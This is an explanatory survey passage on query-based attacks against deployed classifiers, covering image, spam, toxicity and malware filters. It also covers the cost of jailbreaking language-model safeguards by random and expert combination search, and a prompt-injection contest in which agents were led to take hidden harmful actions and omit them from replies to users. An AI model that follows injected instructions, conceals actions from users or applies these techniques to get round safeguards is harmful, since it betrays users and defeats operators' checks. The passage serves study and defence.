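$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

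Here $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. The attacker tries to find an accepted input whose cost is close to the minimum, and does not necessarily have to learn the whole classifier to do so.

If the features can take any value, the attack works like this:

1. Start from the blocked input and change its features, one at a time, to match the accepted input. At some point the answer changes, so the feature changed last must have a non-zero weight.
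2. Use binary search on that feature to get very close to the boundary.
3. Move the same feature one unit away from the boundary. Then measure how far each other feature has to move to bring the input back.

A feature with a large weight needs only a small move to cancel a given change in the margin. In the earlier example, the hidden weights are (2, −1, 0.5, −1.5). Raising the first feature by 1 adds 2 to the margin, and cancelling this takes a move of 2 in the second feature, 4 in the third or 1.33 in the fourth. Their weights must be a half, a quarter and three-quarters the size of the first. The attacker never learns the weights' actual sizes, but multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number wouldn't change any of the classifier's answers.

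With this cost function, the cheapest evasion changes a single feature, the one with the largest weight for its cost. If all four cost the same and the starting margin is 1.0, moving the first feature by 0.5 is enough. (An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget would instead change every feature.)

Lowd and Meek proved that this procedure can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest change that evades the classifier, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. Halving the permitted error adds only about one query per measurement. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result to classifiers with curved boundaries, provided one of the two classes forms a convex region (one without dents or holes).

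### When a word is either present or absent

Binary search doesn't work on a spam filter that records only whether each word is present, because there are no halfway points to test. Lowd and Meek proved that for such filters, even deciding whether a particular word can ever change the answer is NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known. A word with a tiny weight matters only if the other words bring the message almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination is as hard as picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total.

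A spammer doesn't have to solve that problem. If every changed word counts equally, another procedure finds an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, again with polynomially many queries. The spammer starts from an accepted, legitimate message and treats each difference from the ideal spam message as a change. They then undo single changes, or replace two changes with one new one, whenever the message would still pass, and stop when neither step works.

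Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, two linear filters that set their weights differently. Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They ran it 1,000 times for each filter and word list.

| Words the spammer may change | Filter | Median changes | Median ratio to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
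| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The spammer never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, but the query counts are very high for someone sending test emails to their own mailbox. Lowd and Meek designed the procedure to be easy to analyse and expected knowledge of spam to reduce the counts a lot. Even the crude step of trying only common words cut the queries by about nine-tenths, but added 11 changes for one filter and two for the other.

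The table leaves out runs that could not start, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy. In these runs the spammer had an accepted message and a blocked one, but no swap of words in the body changed the classifier's decision. Lowd and Meek suggest that a real spammer could also edit the subject line or start from a different pair of messages.

### A random walk along the boundary

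A deep network's decision boundary is curved, so weights measured at one point may not hold at another. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which doesn't need weights. It starts with a misclassified picture that looks nothing like the original and gradually makes it look more like the original.

For an untargeted attack, the starting picture can be random noise that the network doesn't label "cat". For a targeted attack, it is any picture of the target class. The attacker then repeats these steps:

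1. Draw a small random change and adjust it so that the picture stays at the same distance from the original. This is a sideways move.
2. Query the result. If the network now gives the original label, discard the move and draw another.
3. Otherwise, move a little towards the original and query again. Keep the new picture if it is still misclassified.

The attacker also adjusts the length of each move. Close to a flat boundary, about half the sideways moves should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves within the length of a move, so the attacker shortens the moves. If half or more do, the attacker lengthens them.

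On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's final perturbations were smaller than those from one strong white-box attack and slightly larger than those from another, DeepFool. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries per picture, compared with about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations for DeepFool. At Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, those 1.2 million queries would cost $1,800.

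The attack used most of those queries to make an already faint perturbation fainter. In a targeted example, a picture that started as a Dalmatian looked to people like an ordinary tiger cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still labelled it a Dalmatian. The end point of the walk also depends partly on chance. Ten runs on one image ended at two clearly different perturbations of similar size.

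### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack wastes information. When a sideways move crosses the boundary, the attacker has learned something about which way the boundary faces, but simply discards the move. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer. Their attack also starts from a misclassified picture, and each round has three parts:

1. Use binary search between the misclassified picture and the original to reach the boundary.
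2. Add many small random changes to the boundary picture, one at a time. Query each result, and estimate from the answers which direction leads most directly away from the original label.
3. Take a long step in that direction, halving it if necessary until the picture is misclassified.

The direction estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $x$ is the boundary picture, each $u_b$ is a random direction of length 1, $\delta$ is a small step size and $B$ is the number of queries. The value of $\phi$ is +1 if the network misclassifies the picture and −1 if it doesn't. The formula resembles the NES estimate, but with a plus or minus sign in place of the difference between two losses.

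Each random direction has a part that goes straight across the boundary and a part that runs along it. For every direction drawn, another with the same part across the boundary and the opposite part along it is equally likely. If the boundary is flat, the classifier gives both the same answer, so over many draws the parts along the boundary cancel and the average points straight across it.

A two-dimensional example shows how the three parts work together. Suppose the original is at (0, 0) and the classifier is wrong about every point with a height above 3, so the nearest misclassified points are 3 away. The attacker has reached the boundary at (4, 3), a distance of 5 from the original, and has correctly estimated that it should move up. The published first step in round $t$ is the current distance divided by $\sqrt{t}$. In round 1 that is 5, which takes the attacker to (4, 8). A binary search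 back towards the original then finds the boundary at (1.5, 3), which is 3.35 away. The next two rounds reduce the distance to 3.11 and then 3.05.

Binary search stops slightly on the misclassified side, so +1 answers tend to outnumber −1 answers. To correct for this, the attacker subtracts the average answer from each one and divides the sum by $B-1$ instead of $B$. If 70 of 100 answers are +1, the average is 0.4. Each +1 then counts as 0.6 and each −1 as −1.4, so the rarer and more informative answers get more weight.

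At the boundary, labels are almost as useful as scores. In the linear cat example, an attacker who collects 100 labels there gets the right sign for about 50.8% of the 150,528 values, while the NES attacker got 50.7% from 100 queries with full scores. NES uses two queries for each random direction and HopSkipJump uses one. If both used one, a score would be as useful as about 1.6 labels. Label-only attacks need many queries mainly because the attacker has to keep returning to the boundary and starts at a part of it far from the original picture.

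Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured how the distance from the original falls as the number of queries grows. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network and aim | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, any wrong answer | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
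| ImageNet ResNet-50, any wrong answer | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, one chosen answer | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On a 224 × 224 picture, a distance of 9.75 means that each pixel value typically changes by about 6 brightness steps out of 255, and a distance of 0.84 means about half a step. In the targeted case, the change is still about 47 steps after 1,000 queries, which anyone would notice.

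The picture is misclassified throughout the attack, so the success rate depends on when its distance from the original falls within the perturbation budget. In HopSkipJump's untargeted ℓ∞ attack on ImageNet, the median distance was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. With an ε of 0.05, half of the pictures would come within the budget only after more than 1,000 queries. Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of 31 or 102 queries at the same ε. The two attacks were tested on different networks, and HopSkipJump's ImageNet test used only 100 pictures, but the lack of scores probably raised the number of queries needed at least tenfold.

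With enough queries, a label-only attacker can match a white-box one. HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images after 50,000 queries, with an ε of 0.3, against a network adversarially trained to recognise handwritten digits. A standard gradient attack succeeded on 7.4%. Adversarial training stopped both attacks on most images, and hiding the gradient and the scores added no lasting protection.

### Comparing directions without measuring them

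Newer label-only attacks often move every value up or down by the same amount, as Square Attack does, instead of estimating the gradient. The attacker then only has to find the right list of pluses and minuses. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, RayS. The attacker starts with all pluses and uses binary search to find the distance to the boundary in that direction. They then flip the signs in one half of the list, then the other, then each quarter, and so on, keeping any flip that brings the boundary closer.

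Running a binary search for every flip uses up queries. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these queries by testing two candidate directions at the same perturbation size. If only one fools the classifier, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to know where either boundary lies. The attacker reduces the size only if both succeed, and stops when one fails.

Liu and colleagues replace the all-plus starting pattern with one based on the picture's own mix of coarse and fine detail. Generating this pattern takes no queries. They then flip signs in groups that follow the pattern's shapes, because a group that cuts across those shapes may contain both pixels that should flip and pixels that shouldn't, and their effects cancel. They report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, particularly when the attacker has few queries.

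They also calculate how many random lists of signs an attacker would have to try on a CIFAR-10 picture to find one whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.1. Under a simplifying assumption, their bound guarantees a 50% chance of success after about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ lists. (The paper prints $1.5^{13}$, evidently a misprint.) The bound is loose, and a bell-curve approximation gives about 46 million. An attacker who averages labels at a flat boundary, as in HopSkipJump, would need only about 50 queries to find a direction that well aligned.

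### Training a copy

An attacker can also use the labels to train a substitute model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that this works with surprisingly few labels:

1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs, such as 100 handwritten digits.
2. Query the deployed classifier for their labels, and train a substitute on them.
3. For each input, use the substitute's gradient to find the direction in which its answer changes fastest. Take a small step that way to make a new input.
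4. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 2.

The new inputs tend to lie where information about the boundary is most useful for training the substitute. Random noise didn't work in their place, probably because it looks nothing like a digit. The set doubles each round, so 100 inputs become 6,400 after six. To slow this growth, the attacker can extend only a random selection of inputs in later rounds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) also describes this refinement. In one experiment, random selection reduced the number of queries over ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

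Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers they had trained through the online services of MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They generated the attack images by applying the fast gradient sign method to their substitutes, with an ε of 0.3. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of these images. When the researchers started the substitute's training from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the rate was 78.72%, although that substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly. The table gives the results for Amazon and Google, with either a neural network or logistic regression, a simple linear model, as the substitute.

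| Queries to train the substitute | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic | Google, network | Google, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The researchers measured each rate on 10,000 altered images, so 800 queries came to less than one for every twelve images. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start a new search for each image, but training a substitute model takes the same number of queries however many images the attacker wants to alter.

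These targets were easy because digits are simple, the permitted change was large, and Amazon's classifier was itself a logistic regression. Both classifiers in the table also got about 8% of unaltered digits wrong. On German traffic signs, 64% to 69% of the altered images transferred at the same ε to a classifier the researchers had trained in their own laboratory.

Adversarial training could stop most transferred attacks, but only if it used large enough perturbations. When Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on changes of up to 0.15 and attacked it with changes of 0.3, 38.54% of the images made with the substitute fooled it. Images made directly from the classifier's own gradient succeeded only 10.12% of the time. The training had mostly made that gradient misleading, while the substitute's gradient was still useful for the attack. After training on changes of up to 0.3,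 the transferred images succeeded 1.31% of the time.

Transfer also becomes less reliable when the substitute and the target have different designs. In *Latent Danger Zone*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that perturbations made on a convolutional network may exploit textures that a vision transformer doesn't rely on. They trained an image generator on attacks against one network of each type, together with maps of the regions each network relied on most. The generator alters a new picture in a single pass, and the attacker often needs only one query to check the result, or none. They report better transfer between the two designs than with earlier methods.

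An attacker can combine the approaches by using a substitute model's gradient to guide queries to the real classifier. If the first transferred picture fails, the search still starts in a better direction than a random one.

### Where label-only search struggles

The number of labels needed for a given alignment grows in proportion to the number of input values. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so an equally good estimate takes about 49 times as many queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright still needed tens of thousands of queries to make an imperceptible targeted change on ImageNet. Flipping signs in blocks reduces the search space. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reduces it more drastically by searching the much shorter lists of numbers from which a generative model produces images. As with SimBA's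 wave patterns, a smaller search space may leave out the change that would have worked.

HopSkipJump also depends on extremely fine steps. With the published settings, each binary search on a 224 × 224 image takes about 26 halvings, and the random changes are far smaller than the gap between adjacent brightness levels. A service that accepts only 8-bit images would round these changes away, so an attacker would have to use coarser steps and accept worse estimates.

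Between two texts or two program files, there may be no continuous distance to halve. An attacker can still find one word that changes the decision by swapping half of the words that differ between a blocked and an accepted message, then a quarter, and so on. With 64 differences, this takes six queries. But the attacker can't add part of a word to measure how much it matters. Many of the intermediate messages will be nonsense, and a program that is half one file and half another probably won't run. The classifier's decision doesn't show whether a candidate still serves the attacker's purpose, so each one needs a second check. The same problem arises with safeguard classifiers on language models, where a harmless question is easily accepted but useless to the attacker.

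All the boundary searches need a starting input on the far side of the boundary. For a targeted attack, that means at least one example that the classifier already assigns to the target class, and *GuidedRay* (2026) includes this requirement in its description of the attacker. If every attempt is blocked, the answers are all the same and give the attacker no boundary to follow. Until something gets through, the attacker can only retry without guidance or transfer attacks from a substitute model trained on other data.

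When HopSkipJump attacks a filter, about half of the queries in each direction estimate are blocked. Blocked queries may be worse for the attacker than accepted ones if the operator is counting them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also describes label-only attacks as needing up to tens of thousands of highly similar inputs, a pattern that an operator can look for.

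## What repeated attempts have achieved against systems in use

Most of the searches described so far ran against networks that researchers had trained or downloaded. A company's product is harder to attack because outsiders don't know what data the company trained it on, may not have a full list of its classes, and usually pay for queries.

### Image-labelling services

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision with the search they had designed for partial scores. The service chose from several thousand labels, which Google had not listed publicly, and returned at most ten per image, with confidence scores that didn't add up to one. The researchers started from a photograph of a dog and turned it step by step into a picture of skiers, while keeping "dog" among the labels. The service gave the finished picture a score of 91% for "dog", but it also reported snow (84%) and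 winter (67%), so it still recognised much of the scene. The attack used an ε of 0.1, twice the budget of the group's laboratory tests. The paper shows only this picture and gives no query count. Guo and colleagues later demonstrated SimBA on the same service.

The group's laboratory results suggest what such a search would have cost. Clarifai, another commercial image service, then charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median targeted attack on the researchers' own ImageNet network would have cost about $22 if the attacker could see every score, and $113 if the attacker could see only the top label and its score. With labels alone, the attack took 2.7 million queries, which would have cost about $6,500. Later label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump need far fewer queries.

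In 2017, Brendel and colleagues tried their Boundary Attack on two Clarifai models, one that recognised more than 500 brands and another that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai also returned scores, but the researchers gave the attack only the name. They counted a success when the service named a different brand or person, or none at all. The paper shows five successes for each model but gives no success rate or query count. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. For a few pictures, such as one with a Shell logo, the changes were as faint as in the laboratory. Most pictures needed changes of roughly 8 to 25 brightness steps out of 255, which left slightly visible noise in some of them.

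Attackers who prepare their images on other networks can use far fewer queries. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), researchers made images on their own networks and submitted them to Clarifai without any search. According to Ilyas and colleagues, only 18% of the targeted images made on several networks together transferred. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), attackers used 20 networks of their own and an ε of 12 brightness steps to change Google Cloud Vision's top label on 91 of 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries per picture. At Google's 2019 price, those queries would cost less than half a cent per picture. The attackers did most of the work on their own computers, so Google could not detect it or charge for it.

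The 91% is not directly comparable with the 18%. The Clarifai attack had to produce one particular wrong answer, whereas the attack on Google's service counted as a success if any other label moved to the top. Google's service had labelled the original picture of the skiers both "skiing" and "ski", so an attack could succeed by swapping two correct labels. The newest of these results is four years old, and both companies have probably changed their models since.

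### Toxic comments

Perspective, a service from Google and its Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity, defined as rudeness or disrespect likely to make someone leave a discussion. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini and colleagues (2017) edited example phrases from Perspective's website to lower their toxicity scores.

Perspective returned its scores in real time, so a website could show commenters a toxicity rating while they typed. A hostile commenter on such a site would see a new score after every edit, without having to write a program or know anything about machine learning. However, a low score might not have been enough to get a comment published. The New York Times planned to have Perspective flag abusive comments for its human moderators, who might still have rejected a comment that wasn't flagged.

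*Not-in-Perspective* (2026) found that Perspective API had not improved significantly since those tests. Its experiments negated toxic comments, which changes their meaning, so they tested how well the filter handled meaning more than whether it resisted perturbations. In its code repository, Google advises against using the models for automated moderation because they make too many errors. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026.

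### Malware and network intrusion

An attacker who alters a malicious file has to keep it working, which rules out most random changes. Ilyas and colleagues describe a 2016 attack in which Xu, Qi and Evans took malicious PDF files that a classifier blocked and evolved variants until the classifier accepted ones that still behaved maliciously.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the attacker used a gradient at each step to pick out the most promising changes to a file, tried a number of them, and kept the best. Trying more changes per step raised the success rate, but only up to a point, because the attacker had already used the gradient to find the places that mattered. The paper suggests that real attackers might skip the gradient and choose changes at random. Extra trials would presumably help them more, since they would have no other way to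 narrow the choice.

Intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in a network's traffic, are harder to attack with repeated queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that operators don't build them for outsiders to query. The measurements they use also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one without affecting the rest. Simple changes that need neither queries nor knowledge of the model are more practical.

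### How often real attackers use search algorithms

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and universities, looked for anyone who had used gradients to craft an attack in the real world and could not identify a case. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes their conclusion as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". In 2026, *A No-Defense Defense* still cites them for the absence of any concrete evidence of such attacks in network intrusion. The phishing pages that NIST describes are consistent with their conclusion, since the makers of those pages had cropped, masked and blurred images.

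Published lists of "real-world" attacks can include ones that real attackers would have little reason to attempt. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed a number of these attacks, mostly from ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases the attack would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a production system without malice, for example by making Google label skiers as a dog, and it was unclear who else would want to. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) adds that attackers have other methods besides adversarial examples.

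The evidence is incomplete because operators mostly study the attacks they catch, and a finished message may look the same whether its author used a gradient, random trials or a hunch. A spammer can also run a guided search by hand, without gradients, by keeping the wordings that reached a test mailbox and changing the ones that didn't. The finding of Apruzzese and colleagues is therefore good evidence that attackers seldom need sophisticated mathematics, but much weaker evidence that they don't persist. Judging by the public record, researchers are still the main people running search algorithms against deployed classifiers.

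### Random attempts and expert guidance on language models

The evidence on language models is more recent and includes both attempts and costs. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tested the safeguards of four leading models in June and July 2026. They assembled 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and built a tool that can combine them in more than 100 million valid ways. For each model, they tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 put together by one experienced attacker.

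The full test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a *universal jailbreak* if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried every combination on eight requests per domain and dropped those that failed on more than half. They tested the rest in a larger screening and then on the full set. All the attacks went through the companies' programming interfaces, and none adapted to the model's answers.

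The researchers also sent each request ten times with no jailbreak at all, to imitate someone who simply keeps asking.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Requests answered at least once in ten plain repeats (of 360) | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

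Plain repetition achieved very little. All 17 requests that got through this way were technical questions that didn't state a harmful purpose. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each had one recorded success in 3,600 replies, and both could easily be mistakes by the automated judges. In a check against human labels, the judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes.

Random combinations did much better on two of the models. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of them were universal jailbreaks, so an attacker who tried one after another would need about 16 on average to find one. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker would need 56. With the expert's combinations, these averages fall to 1.3 and 2.2. The expert pool was half the size of the random one, so comparing raw counts understates what expertise added. Per combination, the success rate was about 12 times as high on Grok and 26 times as high on Gemini.

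Much of the expert's advantage came from avoiding techniques that made no difference or even reduced the chance of success. Random combinations often included such techniques, while the expert used a small set that usually helped. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. However, the expert doesn't seem to have found different kinds of weakness from those the random attacks found. Across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the random and expert attacks had a correlation of 0.93.

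On Grok and Gemini, an attacker could make up for a lack of expertise by trying a few dozen more combinations of techniques. FAR.AI spent an average of $58 on random search for each universal jailbreak it found on Grok, and $278 on Gemini. Neither random search nor the expert's choices found any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But before the random search began, FAR.AI had already collected the techniques, adapted them because companies tend to patch the exact published versions, and written the software.

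### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They cover the companies' charges for using the models but not the labour of building the tool. The first screening alone sent each model 40,000 requests for the random pool, or more than 600 per jailbreak found on Grok and more than 2,200 per jailbreak found on Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to be sure it is reliable. Timm and colleagues separately estimated the cost of finding and confirming one. Their hypothetical attacker tries each combination on eight requests, discards it if it fails on more than half, and tests the remaining combinations on about 100. In the four domains where random search succeeded, this would cost $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini. An attacker who skipped the screening and tested every combination in full would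 pay $719 to $954 on Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. Screening takes no expertise and cuts the cost by roughly four-fifths to nine-tenths.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the estimate for a single attacker, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains, at $206. One likely reason is that the single-attacker estimate discounts near-identical jailbreaks. Ten variations on one idea lower the average cost per jailbreak without making the idea ten times easier to find.

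Random search found no universal jailbreak in the biological domain on any model. Grok and Gemini both blocked most plain biological requests before the model wrote a reply (81% to 83% on Grok and at least 97% on Gemini). Outside biology, Gemini blocked almost nothing at this stage, which suggests that a separate safeguard classifier made the difference in biology. But blocking can't be the whole explanation, because Grok also blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, and chemistry was still its cheapest domain for a single attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked fewer than 3% of them and still resisted every attack, so its resistance must have come mostly from the model's own refusals. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all plain requests in every domain.

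Wherever random search found nothing, the estimated cost of "more than $14,200" is inferred from 1,000 failures, not measured. By the rule of three, that many failures without a success put an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of random combinations that work, and the cost is calculated from that bound. If FAR.AI had tested ten times as many combinations without a success, the figure would have been about ten times higher. It is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less.

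The test's judges missed 24% of the successes that people identified, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning setting in the first screening, which should have made them somewhat easier to jailbreak, so their resistance is more convincing. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. However, newer models are not always more resistant. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 resisted all of them in biology but had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

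The largest omission from Timm and colleagues' study is guided search, in which attacks adapt to a model's answers. They left it out because running it at the study's scale would have cost too much, although they expect it to be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that automated querying had got past two commercial safeguard classifiers at a low running cost. The accounts used were exempt from bans, and the attack had taken experts months to develop.

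### A competition to hijack AI agents

Unlike FAR.AI's attackers, human attackers learn from the answers they receive. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest, run by the company Gray Swan, in which hundreds of people competed for $40,000 in prizes. Participants hid their instructions to the agent in an email, a file or a web page. To succeed in most scenarios, they had to make the agent carry out a specific harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final reply to the user. In one scenario, an attack succeeded if the agent marked an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and then left it out of its summary.

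The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or about one in 31. They breached every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes.

Participants had more information than most real attackers would have. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and saw its response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

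Persistent attackers can, however, succeed in a much larger share of scenarios than of individual attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants breached it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. They breached Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, an average of about 320 per scenario. If those attempts had been spread evenly and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have breached about 80% of the scenarios. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others, or participants must have concentrated on a few of them.

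For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The curves for repeated jailbreaking slow down, but they count each goal only once. The competition's total included every successful attack except exact duplicates, so someone who had found an attack that worked could change a few words and succeed again in the same scenario. For several models the count rose faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had discovered an effective approach and were reusing it.

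A few skilled people had a large influence on the results. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. After the competition, the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that takes skill to develop against a strong model can therefore give less skilled people a good chance of success against weaker models in very few attempts.

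The replay also included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. It was vulnerable to 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that difference probably comes from the choice of attacks, because some had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and nobody had been able to adapt any to Gemini 3 Pro yet.

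## Defences that make each answer less useful

An operator can make an attacker's search harder by returning less information. If a classifier returns only labels, the search will probably need at least ten times as many queries as it would with scores. Legitimate users lose the scores too. One company might want to block email at a spam probability of 85% and another only at 99.8%, and they can share a filter only if it returns a score.

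Rounding the scores to two decimal places can hide small changes from an attacker. A network that gives the true class 0.9999 and the runner-up 0.0001 would return 1.00 and 0.00, and it would return the same scores if a change to the input doubled the runner-up's probability. Few users need the missing digits, although someone screening for very rare events might.

Rounding works less well in the middle of the scale. If a picture scores 0.70, the attacker can adjust it until the score is close to 0.695, where the returned value switches between 0.69 and 0.70. The attacker can then treat this switch as a decision boundary and average the answers to tiny changes around it, as HopSkipJump does. This artificial boundary is usually much closer to the original picture than the classifier's real boundary.

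Delaying every answer by a second would make a search of 10,000 queries take almost three hours, but a search of 147 queries would take only two and a half minutes. An email filter could use a longer delay. At one minute per answer, 10,000 queries would take a week, but few people would wait a minute for each answer from a chatbot. Delays only slow queries that depend on earlier answers. Unguided retries can all run at once, and RIBA needed only 13 calls when it sent 64 pictures in each.

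### Adding random noise

Random noise hides from an attacker whether a small change helped. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) studies a defence in which the operator adds fresh Gaussian noise to every input before classifying it. Byun, Go and Kim had proposed the same idea a few months earlier in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks* (2021).

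Suppose a change lowers the margin by 0.004, but the noise gives the measured difference a standard deviation of 0.04, ten times the signal. The attacker then judges the direction of the change correctly only 54% of the time. If the attacker repeats the comparison $m$ times and averages the results, the standard deviation shrinks to

$$\frac{0.04}{\sqrt{m}}$$

After 100 repetitions, the noise in the averaged answer is 0.004, the same size as the signal, and the attacker judges a comparison correctly 84% of the time. After 400 repetitions, the attacker is correct 98% of the time. Using 100 repetitions per comparison would raise the cost of a 22-cent search to about $22.

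An attacker can often use fewer queries by taking larger steps than by repeating queries. A step ten times as large changes the margin about ten times as much, while the noise stays the same. Qin and colleagues found that how well the defence works depends on the ratio of the operator's noise to the attacker's step. On CIFAR-10, the NES attack almost never failed when the noise and the step were equal. But the attacker can't enlarge the steps indefinitely, because long steps give a poor estimate of the local gradient.

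When the total number of queries was fixed at 10,000, averaging ten answers cut Square Attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 12.1%. But it raised NES's failure rate on ImageNet from 76.2% to 78.1%, probably because NES could take fewer steps.

In another comparison, the researchers tuned the step size and the number of repetitions to favour the attacker. The table shows the share of pictures on which each attack failed with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

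| Test images | Defence | Accuracy before attack | NES fails | Square Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.6% | 1% | 2% |
| | Noise | 93.6% | 5% | 11.6% |
| | Adversarial training | 89.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% |
| | Both | 87.4% | 84.2% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet | None | 74.9% | 0% | 0% |
| | Noise | 73.0% | 24.5% | 10.1% |
| | Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 15.9% |
| | Both | 58.2% | 86.4% | 38.6% |

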